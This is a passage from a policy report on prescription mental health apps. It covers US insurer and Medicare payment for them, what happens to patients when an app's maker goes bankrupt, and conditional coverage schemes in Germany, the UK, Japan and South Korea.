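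The companies had announced in October 2025 that CONVOKE met its primary endpoint, and the FDA was still reviewing the app, which it later cleared. So neither a failed trial nor an FDA refusal can explain the change. Boehringer may have doubted that it could sell the app profitably, or decided that a specialist company would sell it better. pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026) mentions speculation that Boehringer is becoming more of an investor in digital health than a seller of its products. The company is still involved in CT-156, a follow-up app for schizophrenia.

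Click now has to market a new kind of treatment with fewer staff and without a large drug company's sales force. But Medicare's billing codes already exist, an advantage Pear lacked. Many people with schizophrenia are too disabled to work, and some qualify for Medicare before 65.

### Why insurers refuse to pay

The FDA decides whether a product meets the legal standard for sale, while an insurer wants to know whether the app would make its members healthier than the care it already pays for, and how long any benefit would last.

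*Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (2026), a policy from the insurer Premera in force since April, sets several conditions for products, the first of which is FDA approval. A product must also improve health overall or be as beneficial as an established alternative. Credible evidence must come from well-designed studies in peer-reviewed journals, and these must show that the changes a product produces "positively affect health outcomes for an extended period of time".

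Premera calls products that do not meet its conditions "investigational", including reSET, reSET-O, EndeavorRx, Rejoyn, MamaLift Plus, SleepioRx and DaylightRx. The policy also applies to managing an investigational app, so a clinician who reviews a patient's progress may not be paid for that time either.

AmeriHealth's *Prescription Digital Therapeutics and Mobile-Based Health Management Applications* reaches a similar conclusion. AmeriHealth acknowledges that the FDA has authorised the products on its list, but says that their safety or effectiveness "cannot be established by review of the available published peer-reviewed literature". The insurer wants objective improvements that last for as long as patients use the product.

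AmeriHealth explains its decision on EndeavorRx in more detail, questioning whether better scores on a computerised attention test are clinically significant when parents and clinicians saw similar improvement in the control group. Several specialists raised the same objection when the trial results appeared, and no later controlled trial of EndeavorRx has resolved it.

The insurers' reasoning is less convincing for insomnia. Aetna's *Prescription Digital Therapeutics* and AmeriHealth both list Somryst as unproven, although its program had two randomised trials, one of which still found a benefit after a year. Aetna gives the same reason, insufficient published evidence of effectiveness, for all 23 products on its list. Such a short list is easy to administer, but it puts a program based on well-tested CBT in the same category as a game whose benefit outside a computer test is uncertain.

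The only apps Aetna covers are FDA-authorised fertility apps used for contraception, because federal rules on preventive care require it to. A company's income can therefore depend more on whether insurers are legally required to pay for its product than on the quality of its evidence.

Some insurers do cover these products. Highmark resumed coverage of prescription digital therapeutics in its commercial plans in 2024, according to Rock Health's *Back from the grave*. PHTI reports that a growing number of insurers pay for DaylightRx. Premera notes that some employers may choose to cover products that its own policy excludes, so a patient's access to the same app can depend on where they work.

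### What Medicare pays for

Since January 2025 clinicians have been able to bill Medicare for digital mental health treatment under three codes.

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| G0552 | Supplying the app and teaching the patient to use it, once per course of treatment |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes a month of managing the treatment, with at least one interactive contact with the patient or caregiver |
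| G0554 | Each further 20 minutes in the same month |

Medicare pays for the app only when it supplements a behavioural therapy plan, not when it replaces a clinician. The treatment must also be medically necessary.

Medicare defined the codes by FDA device class, so a product's eligibility depends on its FDA status. At first the codes covered only devices that the FDA had authorised as computerised behavioural therapy, the class it created for reSET in 2017. Healthcare Brew reports that seven products were initially eligible, which matches the number the FDA had authorised in that class by the end of 2024. A wellness app cannot qualify without FDA authorisation, even if its lessons are identical to an authorised product's. The codes also would not cover an app that a company hopes to sell as a stand-alone treatment.

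In 2026 Medicare extended the codes to the FDA's separate class for ADHD devices. This will probably have little direct effect, because EndeavorRx is for patients aged 8 to 17 and LumosityRx is for adults aged 22 to 55, while most people with Medicare are 65 or older. The extension may matter more as an example to other insurers, since they can use the same codes. But a code is only a way to bill an insurer, and Aetna lists all three among the codes it does not cover for the products it considers unproven.

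Medicare has also not set a national payment rate for the devices. It leaves the decision to the regional contractors that process its claims, and an expert who had talked to them told Healthcare Brew that they needed more direction. Companies sell prescription apps to clinicians, who then bill for supplying them, so a clinic that does not know what its contractor will pay risks losing money on each patient.

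The agency that runs Medicare told Healthcare Brew that it lacked "sufficient, standardized data" to set a national rate, but might set one as the evidence improves. That could take a long time, because uncertain payment discourages clinics from using the apps, and low use produces little of the data the agency wants.

### How many patients have used the codes

Komodo Health, which analyses healthcare data, found that clinicians used the codes for 99 patients over 184 visits in the first three months of 2025. By the end of September, they had used them for 446 patients over 897 visits. A Komodo manager called this "a clear inflection point" and said the treatments were entering mainstream care.

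The comparison makes growth look faster than it was, because it sets a nine-month total against a three-month one. If clinicians had simply continued to treat 99 new patients each quarter, the total would have reached 297 by September:

446 / (3 × 99) = 446 / 297 ≈ 1.5

The nine-month total of 446 patients was about 50% higher than it would have been if use had stayed at its first-quarter pace, but it is still tiny for a programme that insures tens of millions of people. The early figures cannot show whether a national rate would have made much difference, or whether clinicians and older patients had little interest in the apps.

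### Does breakthrough designation help with payment?

Breakthrough Device designation has had no visible effect on coverage of psychiatric apps. The Premera and AmeriHealth policies do not include it among their conditions for coverage. reSET-O and NightWare are on the FDA's list of authorised breakthrough devices, but Premera, AmeriHealth and Aetna cover neither. Medicare's codes for digital mental health treatment depend on a product's authorisation and device class, so a designated app that the FDA has not yet authorised does not qualify.

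Medicare has a separate route to national coverage for a few breakthrough devices each year. This could in principle help an app, but no psychiatric app appears to have benefited. Designation also did not protect companies from commercial trouble. *That rots* (Boyle, 2023) reports that Pear had a breakthrough designation for another app, reSET-A, when it went bankrupt. Motivista had one when Boehringer gave up its rights.

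### Do the apps benefit patients and save money?

PHTI reached a more favourable conclusion than the insurers. It has a non-profit parent organisation and accepts no outside funding, so it has no obvious commercial interest in the result. Its May 2025 review covered 15 products for depression and anxiety, only two of which, Rejoyn and DaylightRx, were prescription digital therapeutics. Independent reviewers examined 103 studies and rated most at low risk of bias.

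The benefit of digital programs depended on what other care people received. Among people with depression who were not having psychotherapy, those using a digital program improved by 3.9 points more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than the control groups did. Among people already receiving usual care, the extra improvement was about 2 points. The 2-point figure is more relevant to prescription apps, since the FDA authorised them for use alongside other care.

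PHTI judged that the two prescription apps produced clinically meaningful improvement and that the evidence supported wider use. It defined "meaningful" as a fall of at least 5 points on the PHQ-9, or 4 points on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, from the patient's own starting score. A product can pass this test even if most of the improvement would have happened without it. Rejoyn patients improved by 6.7 points on the PHQ-9, but this was only 1.6 points more than patients using the sham app.

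A second objection is that many of the underlying studies used inactive controls, such as waiting lists. PHTI acknowledges this and adds that disappointment at having to wait may worsen symptoms. One of the two DaylightRx trials in the review used a waiting list, which may explain part of the app's 3.2-point advantage on the GAD-7. The objection does not apply to Rejoyn's main trial or to the other DaylightRx trial, which compared the app with online education.

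These weaknesses also affect PHTI's estimates of how much each type of product would change an insurer's spending over one year. PHTI calculated the change by subtracting the product's price from the savings that come with better mental health.

| Type of product | Assumed price | Change in spending per million commercially insured members |
|---|---|---|
| Self-guided programs | $2 per member per month | $3.6 million less |
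| Prescription digital therapeutics | $280 per course | $8.7 million less |
| Digital programs combined with therapists | $6 per member per month, plus about $792 a year in therapy for each active user | $25.2 million more |

Prescription apps do well in this model partly because the insurer pays only for patients who use them. With the other two types, an employer or insurer usually pays for every member, including those who never open the program.

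The estimated saving for prescription apps depends heavily on the $280 price, which is far below the $1,000 or more that Pear charged. The estimate also comes from a model, not from insurers' spending records. Most of the studies lasted 6 to 12 weeks, while the model covers a year. PHTI warns that study participants tend to use digital programs more than ordinary patients do. An insurer could reasonably treat the result as a reason to test a cheap app with some of its members, but not as proof that the app will pay for itself.

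PHTI recommends longer studies with control groups and contracts that tie payment to patients' results. Such contracts could help settle the dispute between companies and insurers, because a company confident in its product would bear some of the risk. But a small company may not be able to wait for the money, and a contract that counts every improvement as a success would pay companies for recoveries their apps did not cause.

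Payment and regulation are now so closely linked that psychiatrists are addressing them together. *FDA, CMS, and Digital Therapeutics in Psychiatry* (Torous, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations to both the FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

### What happens to patients when the maker fails

If a manufacturer goes bankrupt, its app may stop working as soon as nobody pays for the servers or adapts it to a new phone operating system, whereas a patient can still finish a packet of tablets. Bankruptcy can therefore delay treatment just as a software failure can, but the FDA's special controls for therapy apps do nothing to prevent such delays.

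Pear said on its website that it hoped a buyer would continue to provide its products to patients, Sleep Review reported. PursueCare relaunched reSET and reSET-O about 18 months after Pear filed for bankruptcy. A course of either lasts 12 weeks, so anyone who lost access partway through would have had to find other treatment long before the apps returned. Their clinicians could also have lost the dashboard when some patients may have been at greater risk of relapse.

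**Updates** depend on the new owner. PursueCare released a new version of reSET in September 2025, according to AppAdvice's *PursueCare RESET®*, so someone is maintaining the app again. But a buyer may not inherit the staff who know how the software works or why it was changed. Pear dismissed almost all of its staff before the auction, then sold Somryst separately from the commercial platform. A new owner without those staff has to check that its updated version still delivers the treatment tested in the trials.

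The problem would be worse for a product that relies on machine learning. If its maker could no longer afford to retrain and test the model, its accuracy could decline without anyone noticing. A company in financial difficulty also has a reason to postpone expensive checks that bring in no revenue.

Monitoring also suffers, because a company that has lost 92% of its staff is poorly placed to read and investigate complaints. Manufacturers must do this to identify the adverse events they are required to report to the FDA. If a buyer takes over the product without the old complaint records, it may treat a recurring fault as a new one.

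The FDA's TEMPO pilot, and proposals to authorise therapy chatbots on less evidence, depend on companies collecting more data once patients are using their products. If a company closes before it has the results, patients will already have accepted the uncertainty about whether the treatment works, and that uncertainty may never be resolved.

The FDA could reduce these risks by asking companies for a wind-down plan before it authorises an app. The company could set aside enough money to keep the app running until current patients finish. Most courses last 4 to 16 weeks, so this commitment would be short. The company could also arrange for clinicians to receive their patients' records, and place the source code, test results and complaint files with an independent party that would pass them to a buyer. Insurers and Medicare could make the same plan a condition of payment, which would also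 cover products the FDA has already authorised.

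## How do regulators outside the United States decide?

Germany's public health insurers pay for some treatment apps before the makers have proved that the apps work. A company normally gets one year to supply the proof, or two at most, and its app should lose its listing if the company doesn't supply it. By the end of 2025, this process had finished for 21 psychiatric apps, and 18 of them had received a permanent listing. Britain, Japan and South Korea also admit some promising software early, but their schemes are too recent for a comparable count.

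In each country, as in the United States, permission to sell an app and a decision to pay for it are separate steps.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls sale | The maker or a private inspection body, under EU rules | The maker or an inspection body, overseen by the medicines regulator (MHRA) | Health ministry, after a review by its device agency | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety |
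| Evidence at entry | Safety and performance; for insurance listing, proof of benefit or a credible plan to obtain it | Safety and performance | Clinical evidence, usually a trial | Clinical evidence, usually a trial |
| What may follow later | Proof of benefit within 12 to 24 months | Further evidence, if NICE recommends early use | A second approval, for software that entered on limited evidence | Evidence from a period of temporary use |
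| Who pays | Statutory health insurers | The NHS, if local services choose to buy | National health insurance and the patient | Largely the patient during temporary use |

### The European Union: Rule 11 and the AI Act

A company needs a CE mark to sell a therapy app in the European Union, where no central agency reviews each product as the FDA does. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For an ordinary class I device, the maker itself declares that the product meets the rules. For a higher class, a notified body, an inspection organisation designated by a national government, must first check the maker's evidence.

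Rule 11 of the regulation decides the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's functions is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I.

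The rule fits diagnostic software better than therapy. A fixed course of CBT lessons delivers treatment but may not inform anyone's decision, so its maker might argue for class I. If the same app also judged whether a suicidal patient needed urgent care, a wrong answer could be fatal, and the maker would struggle to defend a low class. The FDA, by contrast, put therapy apps in one class and wrote special controls for the whole group.

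Software that uses AI must also comply with the EU's AI Act. The act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a check by a notified body, which generally means class IIa or above. The maker will have to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records, and make sure people can oversee the system. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Until then, an AI therapy app must still meet the device rules.

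### How an app enters the German directory

A CE mark allows a company to sell an app in Germany, but insurers are obliged to pay for it only if it is listed in the directory of *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications, or DiGA). Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe any app in the directory, and patients can also ask their insurer for one directly, with proof that they have the condition it treats. About 73 million people have insurance that covers these apps, according to BfArM, the federal institute for drugs and medical devices, which runs the directory.

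BfArM has three months to assess an application. It checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and looks for a "positive healthcare effect", the legal term for either a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their illness, such as taking medicines on time. To prove a medical benefit, the company needs a comparative study with outcomes that matter to patients.

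BfArM can provisionally list an app that doesn't yet have that proof if it expects the company to obtain it during a trial period. The period is normally 12 months, and BfArM can extend it once, to a maximum of 24. Only apps in classes I and IIa qualify. A company must prove the benefit of a class IIb app before it is listed, so the app's classification under Rule 11 also determines whether the company can be paid while it gathers evidence.

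GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, lists every app that had entered the directory by 31 December 2025. Its tables give these totals.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Psychiatric apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 10 | 4 |
| Permanent after a trial period | 18 | 16 |
| Still provisional | 4 | 6 |
| Removed | 3 | 13 |
| Total ever listed | 35 | 39 |

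The insurers define "psychiatric" broadly, including programs for quitting smoking, chronic pain and mild cognitive impairment. By October 2026 the whole directory had grown from 58 apps to 62, of which 50 were permanently listed and 30 were for mental health, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). The insurers had counted 32 current psychiatric apps ten months earlier. Removals or different classification could explain the small drop.

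### Selfapy: six courses, two failures

Selfapy's online course for depression is an example of a successful provisional listing. The course entered the directory without final proof of benefit, and Selfapy charged insurers up to €540 for 90 days of use. BfArM made the listing permanent after 16 months. The price negotiated with insurers is now €217.18, 60% lower.

A company can set its own price for the first year, within caps. The negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, even if the two sides agree on it much later. If a patient started Selfapy's €540 course in month 10, the company kept the full amount. For a patient who started in month 14, it later owed the insurer €322.82, the difference between €540 and the negotiated price.

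Selfapy had five other courses in the directory. The courses for anxiety, binge eating and bulimia also became permanent, the last two after only seven months. BfArM removed the courses for panic disorder and chronic pain because the company had not proved a benefit. The removals suggest that the trial period is more than a formality, and that a company's success with one disorder does not reliably predict its success with another.

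MindDoc, another mental health app, also failed. It joined the directory in February 2024 at €199 per course and left in 2025, after patients had started about 1,500 courses.

### Three apps for ADHD

Three ADHD apps joined the directory within a month of each other in the summer of 2025. Only attexis had already proved its benefit.

| App | Status at the end of 2025 | Price for 90 days | Courses started in 2025 | Courses started per day |
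|---|---|---|---|---|
| attexis | Permanent since 6 August 2025 | €599.40 | 2,100 | 14 |
| ORIKO | Provisional since 9 July 2025 | €479.70 | 6,200 | 35 |
| hiTOCO | Provisional since 16 July 2025 | €599.00 | 1,400 | 8 |

attexis is a three-month program for adults based on CBT, according to psychenet's *Steckbrief attexis* (2025). The drug company MEDICE, which includes attexis in its ADHD range, describes the evidence in MEDICE's *attexis®*. In a randomised trial, core ADHD symptoms fell significantly more in people who used attexis with their usual treatment than in people who had usual treatment alone. The effect was large, and social functioning, quality of life, depressive symptoms and self-esteem improved too.

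These outcomes are closer to daily life than the computer test on which the FDA authorised EndeavorRx. But the control group had no sham program, so some of the large effect may come from participants' expectations and the attention they received. In the sham-controlled trial of Prismira, the American product, adults who used it had no significant advantage over the sham group on ratings of inattention.

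ORIKO's users are also mostly adults, with an average age of 37. Patients started ORIKO at two and a half times the daily rate of attexis, even though only attexis had a proven benefit. Price is unlikely to be the reason, since the insurer pays for either. ORIKO may have better marketing or suit patients better. Doctors and patients do not seem to wait for a permanent listing before choosing an app.

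hiTOCO is for the parents of children with ADHD. The insurers' records give its users an average age of nine, presumably because the prescription is in the child's name.

### Many more patients than in the United States

German patients started about 165,000 courses of psychiatric apps in 2025, at a cost of €42 million. American clinicians used Medicare's new codes for only 446 patients in the first nine months of that year. The comparison is rough because it sets courses against patients, and Medicare covers mainly older people. Still, the difference is so large that payment must be an important part of the explanation, since German doctors know that the insurer will pay when they prescribe a listed app.

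High use does not prove that patients benefit. Across all types of app, patients never activated 18% of the codes that insurers issued. Prescriptions do not state a diagnosis, so insurers cannot tell from their bills whether an app went to someone with the right condition. GKV-Spitzenverband cites analyses by individual insurers in which a notable share of users had a different illness, a reason not to use the app, or no confirmed diagnosis.

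The association also objects to "prescription services", in which a patient fills in a short online questionnaire and then has a video appointment with a telemedicine doctor, who certifies the diagnosis. The patient's own doctor, who is better placed to judge whether the app is suitable and to follow the treatment, may not be involved. Some companies have also advertised "clinically confirmed" effects while their apps were still provisional. American companies can create a similar misunderstanding when they publicise a breakthrough designation.

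Germany is now collecting more information about how patients use health apps. The health ministry's draft ordinance, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2025), aimed to show in more depth what happens in practice. Mittelstand Cafe reports that companies have had to record how long and how often patients use their apps since July 2026, and that the makers of the 50 permanently listed apps must send in their first reports by 15 April 2027. The plan also covers patients' satisfaction and their own ratings of their health.

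Insurers and manufacturers both call the new duty bureaucratic and uninformative. This is too dismissive, because usage data can at least identify apps that most patients abandon after a week. But the criticism is reasonable for the health ratings, which will have no control group.

### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices. It published guidance on mental health software in 2025, which Health Business' *MHRA launches new guidance on digital mental health technologies* summarises. A product must meet device standards if it diagnoses, prevents or treats a condition and uses complex software to do so. A program that selects exercises according to a patient's symptoms may well be a device, but putting a leaflet about depression on a web page does not make it one.

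The MHRA's guidance, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, also explains how to find a product's risk class. British rules are still based on older European directives, which put much stand-alone software in class I. The maker of a class I app can declare that it meets the rules without an outside check, but the EU's Rule 11 might put the same app in a higher class. Companies often need to know both systems because Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. In July 2026 the agency updated the guidance's section on EU classification to match revised European advice on software (MHRA, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, 2026).

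British policy on these products is still developing. The guidance came from a project that began in May 2023, and a second phase, which aims to make regulation and evaluation proportionate to risk, started in May 2026 and will run until autumn 2028 (MHRA, *Digital mental health technology*).

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 as a test scheme for AI medical devices that existing rules fit poorly. A small group of companies works with the regulator to find out, for example, how to test a language model for invented answers or how to monitor a model after sale. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product. The first products were for areas such as lung disease, cancer care and radiology rather than therapy, but the maker of a therapy chatbot would face many of the same problems.

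The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to use. In an early value assessment, it looks at a promising technology before the evidence is complete. NICE can recommend the technology for use while the company and the NHS collect more evidence, recommend it only for research, or advise against it.

In 2023 NICE recommended early use of several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety disorders, with support from clinicians in the NHS's talking therapy services. One of them was deprexis, a depression program. Germany has listed it permanently since February 2021, but NICE found the company's evidence sufficient only for a provisional recommendation.

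NICE also recommended digital CBT, including a game called Lumi Nova, for children and young people with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood. It recommended gameChange, a virtual reality therapy, for people with psychosis who have severe difficulty leaving home, but limited two competing virtual reality products to use in research.

An early value recommendation is weaker than a German listing because it doesn't require local NHS services to buy the product, so a service with no spare money can decline. The NHS therefore risks less money on unproven apps, but companies have less certain income to fund the missing studies.

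### Japan

Japan's health ministry approves therapy apps on the advice of the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency. The ministry approved an app for nicotine addiction in 2020 and one for insomnia in February 2023.

In February 2025 Japan's regulator approved a Japanese version of EndeavorRx, the American video game for ADHD, for children aged 6 to 17. The drug company Shionogi had licensed the game from Akili and sells it as ENDEAVORRIDE.

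Shionogi supplemented the American trials with its own randomised trial in 164 Japanese children and adolescents. One group used the game alongside usual treatment, and the other had usual treatment alone. The main outcome, a rating of inattention symptoms, improved significantly more in the group that used the game.

| | American trial | Japanese trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 8 to 12 | 6 to 17 |
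| Control | Word game | Usual treatment alone |
| Main outcome | Computerised attention test | Ratings of inattention symptoms |
| Result | Significant improvement | Significant improvement |

The Japanese result does not firmly establish the everyday benefit that critics of the American trial had wanted to see. Its outcome was more relevant than the American trial's, but families knew whether their child had the new treatment. In the American trial, which had a control game, symptom ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A trial with a control game and symptom ratings as its main outcome would provide better evidence than either.

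In 2023, Japan also introduced a faster, two-stage approval route for medical software. A company can get a first approval on limited evidence, but must then collect clinical data to get a second approval with a fuller claim. A trial of ENDEAVORRIDE in Japanese patients was already complete when Shionogi applied, so the company had less need of such a route.

Japan also separates approval from payment. Most patients cannot afford an approved app until national health insurance agrees to cover it and sets its price, and they then pay a share of the cost.

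### South Korea

South Korea, unlike the other countries, has passed a separate law for digital medical products. The Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025 and gives the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety rules designed for software rather than mainly for physical devices. It covers digital medical devices, combinations of drugs with digital devices, and health-support products that are not medical devices but whose makers can seek official certification. In the United States, makers of wellness apps have no similar way to show that the regulator has looked at their product.

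The ministry authorised its first digital therapeutics before the law existed. Aimmed's Somzz received permission in February 2023, and Welt's WELT-I followed in April. Both apps deliver CBT for insomnia, and both companies had to provide clinical trial data.

South Korea grants early access mainly at the payment stage. Hospitals can use an innovative device such as Somzz, generally for about three years, before the usual assessment of new health technology is complete. The company collects evidence during this period. Patients pay most or all of the cost, whereas in Germany insurers pay. South Korea's insurance system therefore loses little if an app proves ineffective, but patients lose what they paid for it.

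### How often the promised evidence arrived

Germany has the only long record of conditional entry for treatment apps. Of the 25 psychiatric apps that entered provisionally, 21 had received a decision by the end of 2025, and 18 of those (86%) gained permanent entry. Among apps for other conditions, 16 of the 29 with a decision (55%) did.

Psychiatric apps may have done better because many of them use CBT, which already had strong evidence. Germany's standard of proof may also have helped, because a company can compare its app with usual care or with no app, and either is easier to beat than a sham. Rejoyn, which narrowly missed its primary endpoint against a sham app, might have passed easily there.

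Manufacturers point to the quality of the studies. SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from an association of digital health companies, cites an analysis that found the makers of permanently listed apps had consistently submitted randomised trials, a higher standard than the law requires. A permanent listing means that an app is better than the comparison, but BfArM does not state by how much, and the difference may be small.

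The evidence often arrived late. The 18 successful psychiatric apps needed an average of 20 months. Only four finished within the normal 12 months, and 11 took 24 months or more. Across all conditions, about one in five of the apps that passed kept their place only with restrictions on their original scope.

When the company did not provide the proof, BfArM removed the app. Insurers usually owe nothing for use after the first year, and the company must return any payments it has received for that period. It keeps its first-year income, which came to about €0.8 million for the three failed psychiatric apps, less than 1% of what insurers have spent on psychiatric apps since 2020.

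Recovering payments for an app is harder than removing it from the directory. By the end of 2025, nine manufacturers had declared themselves insolvent, and more than €25 million in repayments for removed apps was at risk. The most extreme case is sinCephalea, a migraine app that BfArM removed after 24 months. A court ordered its return while the company challenged the decision, and insurers continued to pay €690 per course. The company became insolvent in February 2025, potentially owing more than €10 million in repayments. A higher court's decision removed the app from the directory in January 2026, more than three years after it had entered.

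The insurers want to end provisional listing. AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), from the association of one large group of insurers, also calls for an end to free pricing in the first year, a compulsory test period of at least 14 days and a contribution from patients. The industry association BVMed replies that the insurers' conclusions are one-sided, and wants to discuss whether some requirements are unclear or too strict.

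Both sides have money at stake, but the insurers' case against the prices is stronger than their case against provisional entry. The 40 apps that now have a negotiated or arbitrated price average €227, down from the average of €552 that companies first charged. Insurers cannot recover the extra €56 million they paid during the apps' first years. Yet companies did eventually supply the evidence for most of the psychiatric apps, and some of these apps might never have reached patients if their makers had needed to finance the whole trial first. GKV-Spitzenverband suggests applying negotiated prices from the first day. That would remove most of the excess cost and leave much less to recover from a bankrupt company, whether or not Germany keeps the trial period.

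The FDA's TEMPO pilot could adopt the rest of the German arrangement, in which a company knows from the start when its evidence is due and that it will lose its listing if the evidence is inadequate. The sinCephalea case suggests also deciding in advance whether payment continues while a company appeals.
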